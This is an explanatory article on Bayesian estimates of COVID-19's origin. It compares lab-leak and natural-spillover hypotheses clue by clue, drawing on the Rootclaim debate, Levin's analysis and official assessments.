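Both positions are bundles of hypotheses. The physicist Michael Weissman, who thinks a laboratory origin is much more probable, divides each position in two in a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*.

| Bundle | Member | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leak | Collected virus | Researchers stored a natural virus, and it escaped |
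| Lab leak | Modified virus | Researchers altered a virus, and it escaped |
| Natural origin | Market spillover | An animal on sale at a Wuhan market infected people there |
| Natural origin | Spillover elsewhere | An animal infected someone in another place, and people carried the virus to the market |

A spillover is the passage of a virus from an animal to a person. The market hypothesis covers several animals, so its prior has to be divided among them. The raccoon dog, a wild relative of the dog, is the most often suspected, but Wuhan's traders also sold bamboo rats, hares and hedgehogs. Some cases could fit in either bundle. If a researcher caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples in a cave, one person might call that a lab leak and another a natural origin, so an investigator has to decide in advance where it belongs.

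Most of the published numbers come from two analyses. The first is by Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf that applies Bayes's theorem to disputed questions. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, including that a lab leak was more probable, and Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, accepted. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, argued the genetics for Wilf's side in the 15-hour debate, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Practically-A-Book Review*. In the other analysis, *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, the economist Levin (2025) compared the leak of a modified virus with the transmission of a natural one from an infected wild mammal.

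### Closeness to the Wuhan Institute of Virology

The Wuhan Institute of Virology was a leading centre of research on bat coronaviruses, the group from which SARS-CoV-2 descends. To score this clue, an investigator needs the probability, under each hypothesis, that such a pandemic would begin in Wuhan.

Levin estimated that 43.6% of the world's risk of a bat coronavirus leak was in China. He counted each country's research papers on these viruses and divided by its income per person, a rough stand-in for safety standards. Wuhan's laboratories accounted for about 20% of the Chinese research, so a leak would start in Wuhan about 8.7% of the time. For a natural origin, Levin multiplied China's 19.4% share of the people living among the relevant bats by Wuhan's 1% share of China's population, which gives 0.19%. On these figures, the outbreak's start in Wuhan favours a leak by about 45 to 1.

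Miller gave Wuhan a larger share of natural pandemics, about 1.5% based on its population and perhaps 5 to 10% because it is a trading hub. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* counts only city dwellers within a plausible distance of the source, which gives 2.75%, or perhaps 5%. If Levin's 8.7% for a leak is right, natural shares of 1.5% to 5% would reduce the factor from 45 to between 2 and 6.

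The hypotheses within each bundle also differ in how well they predict an outbreak in Wuhan. Levin's 20% is based on all research on bat coronaviruses, which suits a leak of a collected virus. Few laboratories modified such viruses, so Wuhan's share of the risk may be higher for a modified one. Southern China dominates the wildlife trade, so Wuhan was a less likely place for a market spillover than for natural spillover in general. One commenter on a later post, Gelman's *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025), puts the factor favoring a leak at roughly 100 against natural origin in general and 1,000 against the market version. The Wuhan location counts most heavily against the market version, which best explains the next clue.

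### Early cases around the market

The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market, where a few stalls sold live wild animals, is about six miles from the institute, across the Yangtze river. Wuhan's disease-control centre linked the market to 55 of the 174 confirmed cases in which symptoms began in 2019.

Miller argued that about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked at the market, so a leak would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of first showing up there. Wilf replied that the market was indoors, crowded and badly ventilated, and that later outbreaks in Beijing, Singapore and Thailand also surfaced at markets. Miller thought infected frozen goods explained the Beijing outbreak. Wilf considered it overconfident to put the probability of a first appearance at the market below 1% under a leak. Under a natural origin, he put it below 10%, and later below 3%, because people mostly caught SARS, a related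 disease, from animals at restaurants and other food businesses. On Wilf's estimates, the market outbreak therefore favors a natural origin by a factor of at most 10, and later at most 3, compared with 10,000 on Miller's.

The clue favours only market spillover. If an animal infected somebody on a farm, an infected person still had to bring the virus to the market, just as after a lab leak. Spillover elsewhere predicts the market cases no better than a leak does, so the factor for all the natural origins together must be lower than the factor for market spillover alone. Alexander began with a factor of 10,000, divided it by four because the market represented perhaps a quarter of the opportunity for spillover in Wuhan, and divided it by another five in case he had misjudged the argument, which left 500.

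The facts behind the clue are also disputed. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, notes that several of the earliest reported patients had no known link to the market. In the Beijing outbreak, investigators traced all 377 cases to a market, but the main study of Wuhan linked only 35 of 155 cases to one. Miller replied to similar arguments in the debate, saying that one supposed early patient, from 8 December, had entered hospital for dental problems and caught Covid later. He also argued that the virus could not have spread unnoticed for long, because cases doubled every 3.5 days and an outbreak a month older would have been about 256 times as large.

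### The furin cleavage site

SARS-CoV-2 has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein on its surface where the human enzyme furin can cut it. The cut helps the virus infect cells in the airways. The site comes from 12 extra letters in the virus's genome. Deigin said that none of the other 1,500 or so known sarbecoviruses, the coronaviruses most closely related to SARS-CoV-2, has one. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and American colleagues applied for a grant, under the name DEFUSE, for work that included adding such sites to bat viruses. The funder rejected the proposal.

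The site is evidence for a leak of a modified virus but not for a leak of a collected one, which would have had to acquire the site in nature, just as a virus of natural origin would. If the site is 30 times as probable under the modified-virus hypothesis as under any of the other three, and the two kinds of leak start out equally probable, the factor for the lab-leak bundle is the average, (30 + 1) ÷ 2 = 15.5.

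Miller questioned whether an engineer would have produced this site. Researchers normally use a different sequence, which virologists expected to work better, and usually alter existing letters instead of inserting new ones. The DEFUSE plan assigned the engineering to the University of North Carolina. The Wuhan institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to serve as a starting point. Deigin answered that laboratories often have unpublished viruses, and that the researchers may have wanted a natural-looking site to study how pandemics arise. Assuming this aim makes his explanation less probable, so Wilf's method multiplies by the chance that researchers would have had it.

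The likelihood on a natural origin is the probability that a bat coronavirus has a furin site, given that it caused a pandemic. This is much higher than the probability for a bat coronavirus picked at random, because a virus has to spread well between people to cause a pandemic and the site helps it do so. The site's rarity among bat viruses is therefore also the wrong measure. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning* points out that if only one virus in 800 has caused a pandemic, that virus should have features that are rare among the 800. Nobody in the debate calculated the likelihood to Alexander's satisfaction. Wilf gave the clue a factor of 20 or 30 (Alexander reports both) and Miller gave it 50, so Miller's figure favored a lab leak more than Wilf's did.

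### Two early lineages

The earliest samples of the virus fall into two lineages, A and B, which differ by two letters of their genetic code. Lineage A matches the related bat viruses at both positions, so it is probably older. Yet scientists found lineage B in every market patient whose virus they could classify.

If the virus entered people once, at the market, we would expect to find lineage A among the market's patients. Its absence among them favours spillover elsewhere and both kinds of leak, since the virus could have changed from A to B in people before it reached the market. Defenders of the market origin propose that both lineages arose in animals and spilled over separately. Miller argued that B started spreading first, citing as evidence that it was about twice as common as A and more varied. He also pointed out that the first patients found with A were near the market, and that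 a swab from the market contained it.

If the virus spilled over twice, a leak would be much less probable, because it too would have had to happen twice. Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022), in *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins*, argued for more than one spillover. According to Levin, their Bayes factor for two introductions over one was originally 62, fell to 4.3 in a published correction, and drops below 1 once further errors are fixed. Levin and Weissman both favour a leak, but the reduction to 4.3 came from the paper's own correction. Even the original 62 was not a Bayes factor for a natural origin, because it compared two introductions with one, and a single introduction is possible under all four hypotheses.

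### No infected animal

Investigators took 457 samples from 188 animals at the market and found no SARS-CoV-2 in any of them. Chinese authorities reported negative results from more than 80,000 further animal samples. By contrast, researchers had found the earlier SARS virus in civets at southern Chinese markets. Johns Hopkins reviewers, summarising a paper that favours a natural origin, acknowledge that nobody has found direct evidence of a spillover from an animal.

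The failure to find an infected animal counts against both natural-origin hypotheses, especially market spillover, because investigators looked hardest there. How much it counts depends on how likely they were to find an infected animal if there was one. Miller argued that a single infected raccoon dog would have been enough to start the outbreak, and dealers may have sold or removed it before sampling began in January 2020. Weissman replied that raccoon dogs caught and passed on the virus only weakly in experiments, and that the amount of viral material in the market's swabs did not rise with the amount of genetic material from any likely host animal.

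The lab-leak bundle has a similar gap, since nobody has shown that a Wuhan laboratory held SARS-CoV-2 or a virus close enough to make it from. Levin answers that somebody would have promptly deleted any evidence, so the institute's officials and other investigators would have found nothing. Defenders of the market origin similarly say that the infected animals had gone. Both explanations may be right, but an investigator who scores one absence also has to score the other.

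### Adding up the clues

The table applies the scoring procedure to four members of the bundle and five clues, with invented numbers loosely based on the debate. It leaves out the lineages because their interpretation is too uncertain, and assumes that the clues are independent given each member.

| Member | Prior | Wuhan | Market cases | Furin site | No animal found | No laboratory source found | Posterior |
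|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected virus | 5% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8% |
| Modified virus | 5% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 23.4% |
| Market spillover | 45% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | 70.2% |
| Spillover elsewhere | 45% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1 | 5.6% |

With these numbers, the probability of a natural origin falls from 90% to 76%, and that of a lab leak rises from 10% to 24%. The result is sensitive to both the likelihoods and the priors. If outbreaks surface at markets more readily than Miller thinks, the likelihood of market cases might be 0.05 instead of 0.01 under the three members that need an infected person to bring the virus to the market. The probability of a lab leak would then be 55%. With the original likelihoods and a prior of 25% for each of the four members, it would be 74%.

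The table also shows how switching members can inflate the probability of a bundle. Someone defending a natural origin may treat the market cases as strong evidence and then, when asked about the missing animal, suggest that the spillover happened on a distant farm. This gives market spillover the 0.8 that belongs to spillover elsewhere, and it raises the probability of a natural origin from 76% to 92%. Someone defending a lab leak makes the same mistake by citing the furin site as a sign of engineering and then answering Miller's doubts about engineering by suggesting that the lab had collected a natural virus.

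### The published results

Two judges decided the Rootclaim debate in 2024, and both chose Miller. Each included a calculation but gave it little weight. Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician, doubted that a Bayesian calculation was an appropriate way to estimate the answer. Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in microbiology, thought such methods make reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective. Wilf did not change his mind, and Rootclaim's updated analysis gave a lab leak an even higher probability.

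Alexander compared six estimates, from the two debaters, the two judges, himself and another viewer, Daniel Filan. The highest odds were about 10²³ times the lowest. Without Miller's estimate the ratio was about 10⁷, and among the four non-debaters it was 50. A factor of 50 can turn an 80% probability of one origin into more than 90% for the other. Alexander's own calculation first gave a 99.999% probability of a natural origin, because of errors, and then 95%. The probability he actually held was about 90%.

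Levin's paper arrives at 14,900 to 1 for a leak. He started from even odds and multiplied four Bayes factors:

| Question | Factor for a leak |
|---|---|
| Why did the pandemic begin in China? | 2.3 |
| Why in Wuhan? | 20 |
| Where did patients with no known market link live? | 27 |
| Which market vendors fell ill, and when? | 12 |

The third factor reflects cases across the river from the market, near several laboratories, even in less crowded neighbourhoods. The fourth reflects Levin's finding that vendors' risk depended on their distance from earlier cases but had no clear relation to their distance from raccoon dogs. An earlier version of Levin's analysis gave odds of 100 million to 1, according to Scott Sumner's *Three Bayesian estimates*. Sumner, also an economist, put the odds at 10 to 1 for the market.

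Levin tested his method on SARS and got odds of 100 million to 1 against a lab leak. But he got that figure by multiplying four round-number estimates of 1 in 100, so the test shows only that the method can favour a natural origin.

When asked whether Levin's analysis was sound, Gelman said he didn't know. He thought the main difficulties were in the likelihoods, because analysts have to choose what counts as data and because "lab leak" and "wet-market leak" are composite hypotheses that aren't clearly specified.

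### Where the numbers diverge

Levin's result depends heavily on the choice of members. As Weissman points out, Levin tested only the market version of natural origin. Suppose market spillover and spillover elsewhere had equal weight, and spillover elsewhere predicted the pattern of cases as well as a leak did. The factors of 27 and 12 would then apply to only half of the natural bundle, and 14,900 would fall to about 92. That still favours a leak, but about 160 times less strongly.

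The choice of data matters at least as much. Levin's four factors leave out the concentration of early cases at one market. His model of where patients lived takes the market-linked cases as given, and his model of vendors takes the overall number of vendor cases from the data. Dividing 14,900 by Alexander's factor of 500 for this clue would leave about 30, and dividing it by Miller's 10,000 would leave about 1.5. Levin's factors also exclude the genetic evidence, including the furin site.

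Priors explain less of the gap. Levin based equal priors on expert panels that had declared both origins plausible, and considered 100 to 1 either way as alternatives. Even with a prior of 100 to 1 against a leak, his result would be 149 to 1 in favour. Priors matter more when the likelihoods are closer to balanced, as in the table of invented numbers. They can also lead to double counting, though Alexander and Miller disagreed over whether an analyst does this by using a prior for a lab leak, a factor for Wuhan and a factor for the institute's chance of losing a virus.

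Some of the most extreme numbers come from multiplying the probabilities of clues as if they were independent. Miller showed a slide that multiplied about twenty steps and gave a lab leak a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵. One step might be that researchers chose an unusual furin site, and another that they put an unusual letter in front of it. If these have probabilities of 1/10 and 1/20, multiplying gives 1/200, but a team that does one odd thing is more likely to do another, so the joint probability should be higher. Alexander suspected that Miller was partly teasing Rootclaim. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning* deliberately constructs a similar argument. It gives a leak a 1 in 1,000 chance of surfacing at the market, squares this because there were supposedly two spillovers, and gets 1 in a million, but doubts that anyone takes this figure seriously.

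The debaters also differed on how much to allow for their own mistakes. Wilf's example is a DNA match that would occur by chance once in a billion. An innocent suspect is much more likely than that to match, because laboratories make errors and people plant evidence. By the same reasoning, suppose there is a 5% chance that Miller is wrong about markets and that, if he is wrong, a leak would surface at Huanan one time in 20. The likelihood is then at least 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is 25 times his figure. Wilf said he could have argued for one in a million on the furin site but had chosen a less extreme number to allow for such errors. He complained that the judges compared his adjusted number with Miller's unadjusted one. An investigator should make the same kind of allowance for every clue. Otherwise the comparison will favor the side that allowed less for its own mistakes.

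Coincidences that people noticed afterwards are the hardest part to correct. One blogger, Roko, thought it suspicious that the pandemic began within about two years of renewed American funding for risky virus research, when it could have begun at any time in roughly 80 years. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning* argues that the research had been possible only since about 2011, so the window was eight years and the probability of the coincidence rises from 1 in 40 to 1 in 10. Nobody had counted how many other Chinese laboratories had plans that would have looked equally suspicious if the outbreak had begun near them. Supporters of a market origin point to a photograph of a raccoon dog that a virologist took at the market in 2014 to illustrate where a pandemic might start, but Wilf objected that people found the picture by searching afterwards. Alexander thinks the furin site is less open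 to this objection, because people suspected a leak before anybody noticed the site.

### Official and scientific assessments

The World Health Organization's 2025 report calls a natural origin the "best supported hypothesis" on the available scientific data, but says the origin will remain unsettled until China and others supply more information or new data appear. The report cites the French National Academy of Medicine, which compared the two bundles in April 2025 without reaching a firm conclusion. Gelman quotes both and was inclined to follow the WHO for now because he could not judge the biology himself.

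The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) takes the opposite view and presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. Some agencies of other governments have published assessments that rely partly on secret information, which outsiders can't score.

A survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists found that most favoured a natural origin, though some claimed to know of a study that did not exist. A group of experienced forecasters put the probability of a natural origin at 75%. In polls that Alexander cites, about 66% of Americans believed in a lab leak and 16% in a natural origin.

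The argument has continued in 2026. In *Animal spillover?*, Carlson (2026) reported for NPR in July that it had been revived by the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, a leading American health official at the time. The latest detailed challenge to the market studies is Weissman's critique, due to appear in September. He states that it concerns only the market origin and has no direct bearing on other theories of a natural origin. If his critique is right, some of the probability assigned to the market origin should move to spillover elsewhere as well as to the two kinds of leak.
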